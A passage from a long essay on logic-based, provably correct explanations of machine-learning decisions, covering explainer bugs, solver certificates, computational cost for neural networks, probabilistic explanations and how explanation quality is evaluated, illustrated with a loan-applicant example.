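That standard is harder to apply to images. A network that reads scans uses thousands of pixels, so a short explanation is probably even less likely to guarantee the output than it was for German credit. But nearly all combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, and a counterexample made of noise is unconvincing. Simple rules mined from a table can exclude many impossible people, such as an unmarried husband, but nobody has a comparable list of rules for scans. Nobody knows, therefore, how often a hospital's heat maps are wrong in this sense, and the faithfulness measures that the hospital could use instead often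 disagree with one another.

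## What a proof leaves open

Suppose the lender replaces its heuristic explanations with a tool that proves every reason it gives. This removes the risk that a stated reason doesn't guarantee the formal model's output. Contrary to the third premise of the argument, explanations can still be wrong, because Ana and Ben deal with a bank, a piece of software and a letter, and errors can occur in all three.

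### A correct reason for a bad decision

A solver can prove that an explanation is correct even when the decision it explains is unjust, as when a model refuses every woman who has no guarantor. Defenders of proof can reply that the model was already biased and the explanation revealed it. The same methods can also search for bias directly. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) applies them to random forests, in which many decision trees vote on the output. It translates a forest into logic and uses the translation both to explain outputs and to check whether the forest is fair with respect to a sensitive attribute such as sex.

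This works if the unfairness is visible in the model's features. Suppose the lender counts only a full-time job as a steady income, and that most part-time workers in its town are women. The model has no feature for sex, so no explanation includes it and a solver can't check for it. Somebody has to discover the effect by counting how many men and women the lender refuses.

A correct explanation can also be too narrow to reveal a model's mistake. PyXAI's *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, a web page by the developers of a library that computes logic-based explanations for models built from decision trees, gives an example. A model that decides who may take a drug approves it for a 25-year-old. One correct explanation is "age 25", because the model approves everyone of that age. Another is "older than 5 and not older than 30". A doctor who knows that children must not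 take the drug would object to the second explanation, since it covers six-year-olds, but would see nothing wrong with the first.

*Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*, the paper the page replies to, used a definition that allows only the first kind. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (2025), which has some of the same authors, deals with the second kind. It shows that software can in practice find the explanation with the widest conditions.

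Even a wide explanation only helps a doctor who already knows better than the model. *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy* (2026) uses logic-based explanations for a model that predicts sudden death in people with heart damage from Chagas disease, a parasitic infection. If a solver proves that certain test results guarantee a prediction of low risk, a doctor may have no rule to compare this with. The proof only guarantees what the model will predict, so follow-up data are needed to find out whether patients with those results survive.

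### The vacuum cleaner with a worn sensor

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's specification assumes that the front sensor reports an obstacle exactly when there is one. After two years, the sensor's cover is so scratched that it reports obstacles that don't exist, and the robot turns back at the bedroom door. The explanation software derives, by valid steps, that something was blocking the doorway, even though the doorway was clear.

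The derivation showed only that something was in the way if the robot matched its specification. Schwammberger requires the descriptions of the system and its environment to be provably correct, so by her definition this explanation was never correct. Her definition is consistent, but it doesn't help the owner, because the software can't detect that its assumption has become false. Her descriptions of the environment are also supposed to include models of how people behave, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove those correct.

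A more practical reply is to include the fault in the specification, as Schwammberger does when she lists an obscured sensor among the possible reasons for an action. The software would then derive "an obstacle or a faulty sensor", which is true and lets the owner know what to check. Engineers can also limit the explanation to what the sensor reported. "The robot turned back because its sensor reported an obstacle" remains true however worn the sensor is. Schwammberger also suggests that a second system could supply information about the surroundings that the first one lacks. A camera in the hall, for example, could report that the doorway was clear. The camera may also fail, but probably not at the same moment and in the same way, so the extra measurement makes the explanation more reliable without adding a proof.

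An explainer's copy of a model can differ from the model in use. The Chagas researchers faced this risk with XReason, a tool that explains models trained with the program XGBoost. The public version of XReason depended on an old version of XGBoost, which could have changed the model's behaviour significantly, so they wrote their own explainer using a solver called Z3.

PyXAI had a related problem with XGBoost models. These models add the scores of their trees to a starting value, which newer versions of XGBoost store differently. According to PyXAI's *Release Notes*, this change caused wrong predictions and explanations until PyXAI 2.0.0 fixed the problem.

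Such an error could go unnoticed. Suppose the starting value is 0.5, the bank's model approves any total above zero, and an explainer wrongly uses 0 as the starting value. If the trees add up to −0.6 for one applicant, the total is −0.1 in the bank's model and −0.6 in the explainer, so both refuse. But the explainer counts a reason as sufficient if it keeps the trees' sum below zero, and the bank's model approves an applicant whose sum is −0.2. The explainer can therefore prove that every applicant who fits the reason is refused, even though the bank's model approves some of them.

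### Bugs in the explainer

Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues write in *PyXAI* that their library generates explanations from the model itself, "ensuring them to be faithful". Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested the library in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025). They measured how many of its abductive explanations failed to guarantee the output, and how many guaranteed it but contained something unnecessary. They also checked contrastive explanations, and reported numerous discrepancies.

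PyXAI's developers admitted one real bug. The vote in a random forest with an even number of trees can be tied, and the library misapplied the rule for ties. Suppose a forest of four trees refuses applicants when the vote is tied, but the explainer assumes that it approves them. If a steady income always gives an applicant at least two votes for approval, the explainer will conclude that a steady income guarantees approval. But the forest will refuse an applicant who gets only those two votes. The developers fixed the bug and said that such cases did not seem very common and would probably be rarer in forests with more trees.

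They attributed most of the other discrepancies to different definitions. Huang and colleagues fix features at their exact values, whereas PyXAI combines conditions that occur in the trees. For the 25-year-old patient, "older than 5 and unvaccinated" is minimal under PyXAI's definition, because neither condition is enough alone. Under the testers' definition, the vaccination condition is unnecessary, because the patient's exact age determines the result with or without the vaccine.

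The developers also replied that two of the incorrect contrastive explanations do not occur if the library uses its domain theory, as it should. A domain theory is a set of rules about how conditions are connected, such as the rule that anyone over 30 is also over 5. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the algorithm, but a hospital that ran the library without those rules could still get wrong explanations.

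The bug shows that a rigorous definition does not make the software that implements it correct. It is still a less serious problem than the errors of Anchors, because developers can fix a bug for every user once somebody finds it, while Anchors can produce wrong explanations even when it works as intended. The dispute over definitions seems harder to resolve. One group of specialists called many explanations wrong that another group called correct, so the label "provably correct" tells customers little if they don't know which definition the vendor used.

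### Checking the solver

Explainers usually rely on a solver, which can have its own bugs. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, notes that researchers have found dozens of bugs in Z3 that could make it give wrong answers. He reports defects in five solvers. Four, including Z3, could wrongly report that a problem had no solution, and the fifth produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one in its input.

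The remedy is for the solver to write a certificate, a proof that a much simpler program can check. The certificate for Ben's refusal would be very short. These are the constraints, with the demand for an approval already built into the first two:

1. steady income OR guarantor
2. clean record OR guarantor
3. no clean record
4. no guarantor

The certificate is "4, 2, 3". Constraint 4 excludes a guarantor, so constraint 2 requires a clean record, which constraint 3 forbids. A checker only has to follow the list, without searching for anything, so it can be small enough for people to prove it correct.

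Philipp had AI agents write such checkers and the proofs that they work, while a human reviewed only the specifications. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 answers the solver gave during the verification of 20 software packages. The work concerns security software, but explainers could use the same kind of certificate. One test also showed how easily a proof can miss an error. A deliberately damaged checker passed verification and then printed "verified" every time it rejected a certificate, because the proof had not covered the last step, printing the result. Philipp then extended the proof to cover the choice of which result to print.

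Certificates would probably not have caught PyXAI's tie bug, since a solver's proof can be valid even when the forest it reasons about has the wrong rule for ties. Ruling out that kind of error requires proving the explainer itself correct. *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, by Hurault and Marques-Silva, did this for monotonic classifiers, models in which a better value for a feature never leads to a worse outcome.

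The lender's rule is monotonic, which makes explanations easy to check. To find out whether a guarantor is sufficient for approval, an explainer only has to run the model on the worst possible applicant who has one. If the model approves that applicant, who has no steady income and a bad record, it will approve everyone else with a guarantor. To check Ben's explanation, the explainer runs the model on the best possible applicant with a bad record and no guarantor. Because the explainer runs the model directly, there are no constraints to get wrong.

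Hurault and Marques-Silva proved their algorithms correct with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and then generated the working explainer from the proofs. The approach scaled well in their experiments, but it assumes that the model is monotonic, and many models are not. In his 2024 survey, Marques-Silva could still cite certified explanations only for monotonic classifiers.

### Choosing a convenient reason

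Ana's approval has two correct explanations, but she has her loan and may not mind which one she hears. The choice matters more to Cara, an applicant with no steady income, a bad record and no guarantor. Her refusal has two abductive explanations:

- no steady income and no guarantor
- a bad record and no guarantor

Suppose Cara's record is bad only because the lender lost one of her payments. She could demand a correction if she knew, so the lender would rather not mention the record. It tells her that it refused her because she has neither a steady income nor a guarantor. A solver can prove that this explanation is correct and minimal. Cara then finds a permanent job and applies again, but the lender refuses her because of her record.

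The lender could keep the record out of Cara's explanation without tampering with any software, by having the deletion algorithm try removing "record" first. Her lack of income and of a guarantor already ensures a refusal, so the algorithm would drop the record. A better proof would not help, because the explanation is already true. The lender controls which explanation Cara gets, and its interests are opposed to hers.

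Giving Cara every explanation would prevent this, but there may be far too many. If a lender refuses anyone with at least ten bad answers out of twenty, an applicant with twenty bad answers has 184,756 minimal explanations, one for each way of choosing ten answers.

A summary may be more practical. Marques-Silva distinguishes features that occur in at least one abductive explanation from those that occur in all of them. Cara's letter could have said that the lack of a guarantor was part of every reason for her refusal, and that income and record were each part of some reason. She would then have known to look at her record.

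Features of the second kind are also easy to find. By the hitting-set theorem, a feature is in every abductive explanation if changing it alone could change the decision. A solver can test this in a single run. Finding all the features that occur in at least one explanation can be much harder. Alternatively, someone other than the lender could fix the order of the features in advance, or the software could choose it at random. With a random order, the explanation would still sometimes leave out the record, but the lender could no longer ensure that it did.

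### From the formula to the letter

The solver proves a statement about variables, and somebody has to turn it into a sentence. Schwammberger calls this step "informalising" and leaves it mostly to future work.

Ben's letter says the lender refused him "because of your credit record and because you have no guarantor". He could easily read this as two problems he must solve, although solving either one would be enough. He might also assume that his income counted against him a little, since the letter doesn't say it was irrelevant.

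Contrastive explanations can leave out even more. If the 25-year-old patient hears only that the answer depends on his age, he may expect it to change on his next birthday, but PyXAI's developers point out that the answer is the same at 26. It would change only if he were 5 or younger, or if he were over 30 and vaccinated.

Software can check some of this. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) trains two neural networks together to describe certificates in ordinary language. In a cycle-consistent design, one network writes the description and the other translates it back, so software can compare the result with the original. The method requires the certificate to support every factual claim in the text. The paper also recognises that a ten-step path may be clearer without all its steps, but that an omission from some kinds of certificate can undermine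 the proof.

Translating the letter back would reveal if it wrongly gave Ben's income as the reason, but not if Ben misread it, because a network could correctly recover "bad record and no guarantor" from a sentence that Ben understands differently.

Another approach is to show people the reasoning as well as the conclusion. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2025) converts a solver's proof into a sequence of steps for a human reader and removes variables that only the solver used. Ben's certificate might become: "You have no guarantor. Without one, we require a clean record. Yours is not clean." This is clearer than the letter, and it correctly suggests that either a guarantor or a clean record would help.

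For a decision this simple, the lender could also use a fixed sentence that people have reviewed in advance: "We refuse everyone who has a bad credit record and no guarantor, whatever their income." This is almost a literal translation of the formula, but the solver represents the record only as a variable that is 0 or 1. If the lender sets it to 0 after a single late payment, "bad credit record" will mislead Ben, and no proof about the variable can correct that.

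### Which gaps more proof can close

Further proof can deal with most software faults. Certificates protect users from a faulty solver. A certified explainer also covers the algorithm and, for monotonic classifiers, removes the translation into constraints. People still have to trust some things, but the list can be short. Philipp's system attaches such a list to every result, including the proof checker, the code that reads the input files and the human review of the specifications. He accepts that a wrong specification could pass that review. A lender could add a similar list to its explanations, stating the model version, the definition of an explanation and how it chose among the possible reasons.

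Proof can help us choose a reason by identifying the features that matter, but it cannot settle which of two true reasons Cara should hear. It also cannot show that a sensor still works, that the lender's definition of a steady income is fair, or that Ben understood his letter. Establishing those things takes measurements, statistics, rules for lenders and tests with readers.

The third premise therefore holds only for the risk that an explanation misstates the formal model, and only if the tools work. This is no argument for heuristic methods such as LIME or Anchors, because a biased model, a worn sensor or a badly worded letter causes the same problems for their explanations, which may also misstate the model. A proof could make matters worse in one respect, if people who hear that an explanation is "proved" stop checking what the proof did not cover.

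## What proof costs in computing time and length

Explaining Ben's refusal took three runs of the solver, each almost instant. For a trained model, the time depends mostly on the kind of model. Proving explanations for neural networks takes so long that researchers usually prove something weaker. Proved explanations can also be too long for anyone to use.

### Quick models and hard ones

Decision trees are quick to explain. Suppose the lender writes its rule as a tree that tests for a guarantor first, then income, then the record. Only two paths end in approval: "guarantor", and "no guarantor, steady income, clean record". To check that "bad record and no guarantor" guarantees a refusal, a program confirms that each of these paths requires something such an applicant lacks. The work grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

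Proved explanations are also quick to compute for naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each feature as a separate piece of evidence. With two possible outcomes, such a classifier adds up points and compares the total with a threshold. The lender's rule fits this form, with 2 points for a guarantor, 1 for a steady income, 1 for a clean record, and approval at 2 points or more. To check whether Ana's guarantor is enough, a program assumes the worst case, in which she gets no points for income or record. Her total is still 2, so the guarantor is enough. The program can also use the points to find the shortest explanation. Ana has 4 points, 2 more than she needs, so the program drops the features worth least until it has used up the surplus. This removes income and record and leaves only the guarantor.

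For a decision tree, the shortest explanation is much harder to find than one with no unnecessary features. An explanation has to rule out every path to the other outcome, and choosing the fewest features that do so means finding the smallest hitting set. This problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The shortest contrastive explanation is easy to find, though. A program counts how many features would have to change to reach each path with the other outcome, and picks the path with the fewest changes.

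With a neural network, even checking one proposed explanation is hard. The search for a counterexample is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. The deletion algorithm needs one such search for every feature. Finding the shortest explanation is harder still and belongs to a complexity class called Σ₂ᵖ. A program can quickly confirm that a short explanation guessed for a decision tree is correct, but confirming one for a network means ruling out every possible counterexample.

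The table combines results from earlier work collected by Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) in *Unifying Formal Explanations* and by Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026). "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Find an abductive explanation | Fast | One NP-complete search per feature |
| Find the shortest abductive explanation | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
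| Find the shortest contrastive explanation | Fast | NP-hard |
| Find a short set that ensures the output with a given probability | NP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

For problems in the last class, NP^PP, a program has to count how often the output stays the same, which can take far longer than finding a single exception.

All of these results describe the worst case. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) reports that finding the shortest explanation is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard for random forests, yet solvers can analyse large forests efficiently. A bank may therefore be able to explain its own model quickly, even though no known method is always quick.

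Explaining a whole model can be easier than explaining one decision. Suppose an auditor wants a few features that settle most of the lender's decisions. If all combinations of features are equally likely, two random applicants who both have a guarantor, or both lack one, get the same decision 13 times out of 16. Requiring the applicants to match on another feature can never lower this average. Bassan, Huang and Katz use that fact to prove that a program can quickly find a set with no unnecessary features. Their result applies to any model, even a neural network, if the average is taken over a fixed dataset.

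Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, object that a dataset covers only a negligible part of a large input space, so such a set may miss how features interact elsewhere. Their method covers the whole space and comes as close to the best possible set as the user wants, but its running time rises steeply with the number of features allowed. Either method would suit the auditor, but Ben wants an explanation of his own refusal.

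### Guarantees that hold only nearby

Marques-Silva saw no improvement since 2019 in abductive explanations of neural networks that hold over all inputs. The first experiments used networks with a single hidden layer of at most 20 neurons. His verdict seems slightly too harsh. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) lets every unfixed feature take any value in its range and reduces the time needed for an explanation by up to 89%. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), published two months after his talk, reports explaining deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not handle.

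Still, an 89% reduction in running time makes a program only about nine times as fast. In the worst case, each extra neuron doubles the number of switch settings the solver must check, so a ninefold speedup lets it handle about three more neurons in the same time.

Most researchers have therefore narrowed the claim. Instead of all inputs, they consider only those within a set distance ε (epsilon) of the actual one. A set S of features is then sufficient if

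∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, and |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for every other i) → κ(x) = c

For images, the features are usually pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.01, the explanation guarantees that the output stays the same if the pixels outside S get lighter or darker by up to about 2.5 of the usual 255 steps. This guarantee doesn't cover a different picture, and two scans of the same patient would probably differ by more than 2.5 steps.

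The restriction also makes sense only for features that come in degrees. Ben's record is either clean or bad, so if ε is less than 1, nothing about him can change, and the empty set counts as a sufficient reason for his refusal.

Proofs are easier over a small range because most neurons stay on the same side of zero throughout, so their switch settings are fixed before the search starts. A program can also avoid much of the search by calculating with ranges. In the earlier two-input network, for example, fixing x₁ at 1 keeps the neuron's value between 0.5 and 1.5, so the output is always 1.

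But the calculated ranges can be wider than the range of values the network can actually produce. If two neurons both pass on x₂ and a third subtracts one neuron's output from the other's, the result is always 0, but a calculation with ranges only shows that it is between −1 and 1. A program that relies on ranges never certifies a false explanation, but it may fail to certify a true one. *VeriX*, an early explainer of this kind, keeps a feature when the check is inconclusive. The *VeriX* paper (2022) notes that the guarantee still holds, but the explanation may be longer than necessary.

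### Three ways to reach larger networks

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) replaces the network with a smaller one. The program merges neurons that behave alike, and the smaller network outputs ranges wide enough to include whatever the original would output. Any explanation sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original. The program starts with 10% of the neurons and drops as many pixels from the explanation as it can. When a check fails, it looks for a counterexample and tries it on the original network. If the original's output does not change, the merging caused the failure, so the program splits some neurons again and continues.

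One test network, with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons each, recognised handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. With a limit of 100 seconds, the method produced explanations of 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 for the standard deletion algorithm. The original network would eventually yield the same explanation, but the standard algorithm had dropped fewer pixels by the time limit. Without the limit, explanations for a traffic-sign network still took 2.8 hours per image, down from 6.5.

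Anchors took about a second or less per image in the same study. But even within these tiny ranges, its explanations guaranteed the output for only 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of a set of small colour photographs. These figures roughly indicate how often heuristic explanations of image networks fail the strict test, though Anchors was not designed to meet it.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that drops many pixels at once. This is risky if a program has only tested them one at a time. Ana, for example, could lose either her income or her guarantor and keep her approval, but not both. The method therefore bounds the network's scores with simple sums, which lets it treat the network, near this image, like the lender's points scheme. Each pixel gets a maximum number of points it could contribute to a wrong answer. The method drops the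 pixels with the lowest maximums first and stops before their total could overturn the right answer. It then limits how many of the remaining pixels may vary, which gives tighter bounds, and repeats the process.

On a small network for recognising digits, FAME took 6 seconds and kept 122 pixels, while VeriX+, a successor to VeriX, took 57 seconds and kept 160. On one of the traffic-sign networks, FAME was ten times as fast as VeriX+, but its explanations were slightly longer, at 333 features instead of 313. The largest test used ResNet-2B, a compact network for colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. FAME's main procedure took about 32 minutes per image and dropped 476 pixels on average. The complete process dropped only 241 on average, so its explanations still covered three quarters of the picture.

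A third approach changes what the explanation reports. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, start from the problem that a verifier, the program that checks each pixel, often times out on large networks. A standard explanation then mixes pixels that matter with pixels the verifier never resolved. Their "verifier-optimal" explanations sort the pixels into three groups:

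- invariants, which the verifier has proved can vary;
- counterfactuals, for which it has found a change that alters the output;
- unknowns, for which it ran out of time.

After a timeout, the standard method holds the pixel fixed for the rest of the process. The new method lets it vary in later checks, which makes a counterexample easier to find. On a network with about 230,000 neurons and 17 million parameters, the standard method took four hours per digit and kept 452 pixels without finding a counterexample for any of them. The new method took 74 minutes and kept 457 pixels, including 207 counterfactuals and 249 unknowns. These figures are averages over only three images.

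A counterfactual pixel is not necessarily indispensable, because the change that altered the output may also have involved unknown pixels. In a small example from the paper, this is why a feature that the standard method had dropped returned as a counterfactual. Distinguishing counterfactual pixels from unknown ones is still useful. For one digit, the counterfactual pixels alone suggested how it could turn into another, whereas the standard explanation covered too much of the image to suggest this.

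| Method | Network | ε | Pixels kept | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction and refinement | 1,400 neurons, digits | 0.01 | 204 of 784 | 100 seconds (limit) |
| FAME | Small network, digits | 0.05 | 122 of 784 | 6 seconds |
| FAME, main procedure | ResNet-2B, photographs | 0.008 | 548 of 1,024 | 32 minutes |
| Verifier-optimal | About 230,000 neurons, digits | 0.25 | 457 of 784 | 74 minutes |

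The rows are not directly comparable, because the computers, networks and ranges all differ. The largest network was also specially trained to make its outputs stable and easy to verify, which is probably not true of a hospital's network. The images are also tiny, and a scan of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels would have about a thousand times as many features to check.

Methods have nevertheless improved since 2019. De Palma and colleagues write that explanations with proved minimality had been hard to compute for networks with more than tens of neurons. Their own weaker explanations can now be computed for networks with hundreds of thousands. Better verifiers would let all three methods handle larger networks.

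### More features than a person can hold in mind

People can keep about seven separate items in short-term memory, but they can reason about only four or five that interact, according to psychological research cited by Koriche, Lagniez and Tran. The proved explanations for German credit average nine features, which exceeds that limit. Faster computers would not always shorten them, because for some decisions no short set of features guarantees the output.

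Hundreds of pixels are a different case, because nobody reads an image pixel by pixel. A few hundred pixels might be easy to grasp if they trace the outline of a digit, but they would mean nothing if scattered at random. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, argue that pixels are altogether the wrong level of explanation for people. They work with networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are typical parts of the training images, and then add up the similarity scores.

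One example is a network that distinguishes royal penguins from emperor penguins. It labels a bird "royal", and the explanation is its strongest match, a royal penguin's beak with a similarity of 8. That match is not sufficient for the label, because another image could match the beak just as well and still be labelled "emperor" if it also strongly matched an emperor's beak and neck patch.

If similarities range from 0 to 8, three scores are enough to repair the explanation with the weights in this example, and three are few enough to hold in mind. Similarities of 8 to the royal beak, 1 to the emperor's beak and 3 to its neck patch guarantee "royal", whatever the similarities to the other two prototypes. This guarantee covers every possible image with those three scores, not just nearby ones.

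Soria and colleagues also avoid the solver by using the known distances between prototypes to limit what the remaining scores could be. The proof does not cover the names of the prototypes. "Royal beak" is a name that a person gave to a list of numbers in the network, and if the network actually responds to the background behind the beak, the explanation will be correct about the numbers but wrong about which part of the penguin picture they represent.

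### Allowing exceptions

Another way to shorten an explanation is to let it fail occasionally. A set S is a probabilistic explanation if it keeps the output the same with probability at least δ (delta) and no smaller part of it does so:

P(κ(x) = c, given that xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S) ≥ δ

An abductive explanation is the special case δ = 1. If all combinations of values are equally likely, we can find the probabilities for Ben by counting.

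| What we know about the applicant | Cases refused |
|---|---|
| Steady income | 1 of 4 |
| Bad record | 2 of 4 |
| No guarantor | 3 of 4 |
| Steady income and bad record | 1 of 2 |
| Steady income and no guarantor | 1 of 2 |
| Bad record and no guarantor | 2 of 2 |

With δ = 0.75, "no guarantor" is enough, so Ben's explanation is half as long as before. With δ = 0.95, it needs both features again.

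The table also shows why these explanations are harder to find. With ordinary abductive explanations, fixing another feature never destroys the guarantee, but here adding Ben's steady income to "no guarantor" lowers the probability of refusal from 3/4 to 1/2.

The deletion algorithm can therefore keep an unnecessary feature. Suppose δ is 0.75 and the algorithm tries to drop the guarantor first, then the record and then income. It keeps both the guarantor and the record, because in each case the other two features give only 1/2. It then drops income, which leaves "bad record and no guarantor", although the record is now unnecessary. A second pass would remove the record, but in general a program might have to examine every smaller subset to be sure that none is good enough.

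Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva require only that no single feature can be removed from an explanation. They report that in earlier experiments with decision trees, 99.8% of such explanations contained no smaller subset that would also suffice. Their algorithms estimate the probabilities by sampling or approximate counting. On binarised neural networks, these algorithms produced explanations between one third and two thirds shorter than abductive ones. For German credit, a reduction of that size would cut nine features to between three and six.

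Koriche, Lagniez and Tran fix the length of an explanation and then minimise its exceptions. In their example, an explanation of a loan approval with no exceptions needs six conditions, including income, debts and time in employment. If the explanation uses only the conditions on income and debts, an applicant who meets them has a 2% chance of being refused.

Their explanations can also give each feature a weight, so an applicant with an 8% interest rate might learn that low debts lowered the rate by 3 points and a short credit history raised it by 11. In their tests, such explanations had fewer exceptions than LIME's. Finding the best explanation exactly is too hard when the model is a neural network, so their program minimises a simpler error, which it estimates from samples. They prove that the true error is at most (1 + e^−σ)^k times the simpler error, where k is the number of features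 and σ (sigma) sets how closely the samples resemble the applicant.

When σ = 3, each feature of a sample differs from the applicant's about 5% of the time, and the factor for five features is about 1.3. When σ = 0, all combinations are equally likely and the factor is 32, so a simpler error of 3% would guarantee only that the true error is below 96%. Here too, the guarantee for a short explanation is useful mainly for cases close to the applicant.

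### What a weaker guarantee still proves

For one decision by one model, the probability δ, the range of inputs covered, the number of features and the computing time trade off against one another. A set of features that guarantees the output over a wide range also guarantees it over any narrower range within it, so widening the range never shortens the shortest abductive explanation. In tests by Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, raising ε from 0.007 to 0.012, or from about two steps of brightness to three, increased the average explanation from 59 pixels to 219 and the time from 53 seconds to 110. Similarly, for a fixed range, raising δ never shortens the shortest probabilistic explanation. If the verifier runs out of time, unnecessary features remain in the explanation, but the guarantee is just as strong.

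All of these explanations can still count as provably correct if they state exactly what the proof covers. "These 204 pixels guarantee the digit 7" is false if the proof covered only changes of up to 0.01, but it is true once it includes that limit. An explanation with unresolved pixels is proved to be sufficient but not proved to be minimal. "At least 75% of all combinations without a guarantor lead to refusal" is also provable, and in Ben's case we proved it by counting.

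Sampling is a borderline case between proof and heuristic. A theorem may show that a sampling procedure is right 99% of the time, but any particular explanation could be among the other 1%. Anchors, a heuristic, also has a statistical target of this kind, so the difference between a weakened proof and a heuristic with known error rates is smaller than it sounds.

The probabilities also depend on which applicants the calculation includes. If 90% of the lender's real applicants without a guarantor have a steady income and a clean record, the lender refuses only 10% of them, not 75%. "No guarantor" would then be a poor explanation of Ben's refusal, although the count over all combinations would still be correct.

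Weaker guarantees also bring back the problem that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev illustrated with Bessie and Clive. If the lender tells Ben that it refused him because he has no guarantor, he may meet another applicant who got a loan without one. The full abductive explanation rules out such a case, while a probabilistic one only makes it less likely. A guarantee limited to nearby inputs doesn't rule it out if the other applicant's income or age differs enough from Ben's.

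## What makes an explanation good, and whether it must be true

The lender could give Ben a shorter but false explanation: "To get a loan from us, you need a guarantor." This rule agrees with the model for seven of the eight combinations of income, record and guarantor. It is wrong only about people with a steady income and a clean record but no guarantor, whom the model approves. If Ben believes the rule and finds a guarantor, he gets his loan. According to the fourth premise of the argument for proof, the explanation still isn't good, because an explanation must be correct to be good.

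Schwammberger's definition requires a good explanation to stem from a correct one. Other researchers define a good explanation without mentioning truth, or treat truth as one of several merits.

### A checklist for researchers and a scale for users

In *Measures for explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) distinguish an explanation's goodness from users' satisfaction with it. They define goodness as something a researcher can judge in advance by looking at the explanation. Their checklist has seven yes-or-no items. The judge decides whether the explanation helps them understand how the system works, whether it is satisfying, detailed enough and complete enough, whether it helps them use the system, and whether it shows how accurate and how trustworthy the system is. The judges should not be the people who built the system.

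No item on this list is about whether the explanation is true. The item on accuracy refers to the system's accuracy, so an explanation satisfies it by letting people know how reliable the lender's model is. XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, a web page that summarises the same approach for users of a software toolkit, does include truth. It describes good explanations as "veridical or accurate", but also as plausible, consistent, clear, focused and useful.

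"You need a guarantor" would do well on the 2023 list. A judge who knew the model might not tick "complete", because the rule leaves out the other way to get a loan. Without that knowledge, a judge would have no reason to object, because nobody can tell that a clear and detailed explanation is false just by reading it.

Hoffman and colleagues also write that being an explanation is "not a property of statements", because it depends on what the user already knows and wants. Any judgement made in advance is therefore provisional at best, so they add a satisfaction scale. People who have used the system rate seven similar statements from 1 to 5, and the result measures how well they feel they understand it. Hoffman and colleagues warn that people may be satisfied with a piecemeal or flawed understanding and sometimes overestimate how well they understand complicated systems, though asking them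 to explain one can correct the overestimate.

*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) holds that an explanation should increase trust and satisfaction only when that is justified. If the lender's model had a serious fault, a good explanation would make the loan officers trust the model less.

### What people want to be told

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research on how people explain things to each other. One of its four main conclusions is that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even if they don't mention the other. Suppose Ben asks why the lender approved Ana and not him. The relevant differences are her clean record and her guarantor. If he compares himself with Dan, who has a steady income, a clean record and no guarantor, the only difference is the record. Both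 answers are true, and neither describes the whole model. *Explainable AI* (Miller et al., 2017) presents this as an opportunity, since explaining the difference between two cases is often easier than finding every cause of one.

The contrastive explanations that solvers compute answer the question "What would have led to that instead?" This differs slightly from "Why this rather than that?" because, as Páez (2020) points out in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, it is about a hypothetical change rather than facts.

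Miller also found that people select a few causes from many, and that their selection is biased. Explanation is also social, so what to say depends on who is listening. Finally, causes matter more to people than probabilities do, which is awkward for the probabilistic explanations that researchers use to keep proofs short. Ben would probably get more from being told about his bad record than from being told that the model refuses 75% of all combinations without a guarantor.

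These findings count against the true list of eighty answers from a loan form, because nobody selected anything from it. They do not settle whether the selected part has to be true. An explanation can leave things out and still be true. "You have a bad record and no guarantor" omits most of the lender's rule, but every word of it is correct. However, the lender that hid Cara's bad record from her also made a biased selection, as people do. Miller describes how people explain things, and they sometimes do so to mislead each other.

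### Testing what people have understood

By a more demanding standard, an explanation is good if it measurably improves someone's understanding. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) reports broad agreement that understanding is the goal, but says researchers know little about which forms it takes or how to measure it. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) stresses the difference between understanding something and merely feeling that one does.

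Hoffman and colleagues list eleven ways to find out what a person has understood. In a prediction task, people say what the system will do in new cases and why. In a teach-back task, they explain the system in their own words, and in a "glitch detector" task, they look for errors in an explanation.

Suppose researchers show Ben one applicant of each of the eight kinds and ask him to predict the decisions. He will get four right on average if he guesses, but seven if he believes that everyone needs a guarantor. He has learned a good deal from the false explanation, and might have learned nothing from the eighty-answer list. If the researchers ask instead what he could change to get a loan, he will name the guarantor and miss the clean record. A test of understanding can therefore penalise a false explanation, but only if the testers know where it fails and ask about that.

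*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) describes three levels at which explanations can be evaluated, which are satisfaction, comprehension, and the performance of people working with an AI. It cites an argument that neither satisfaction nor comprehension predicts performance well, so an explanation that is good at one level may be poor at another.

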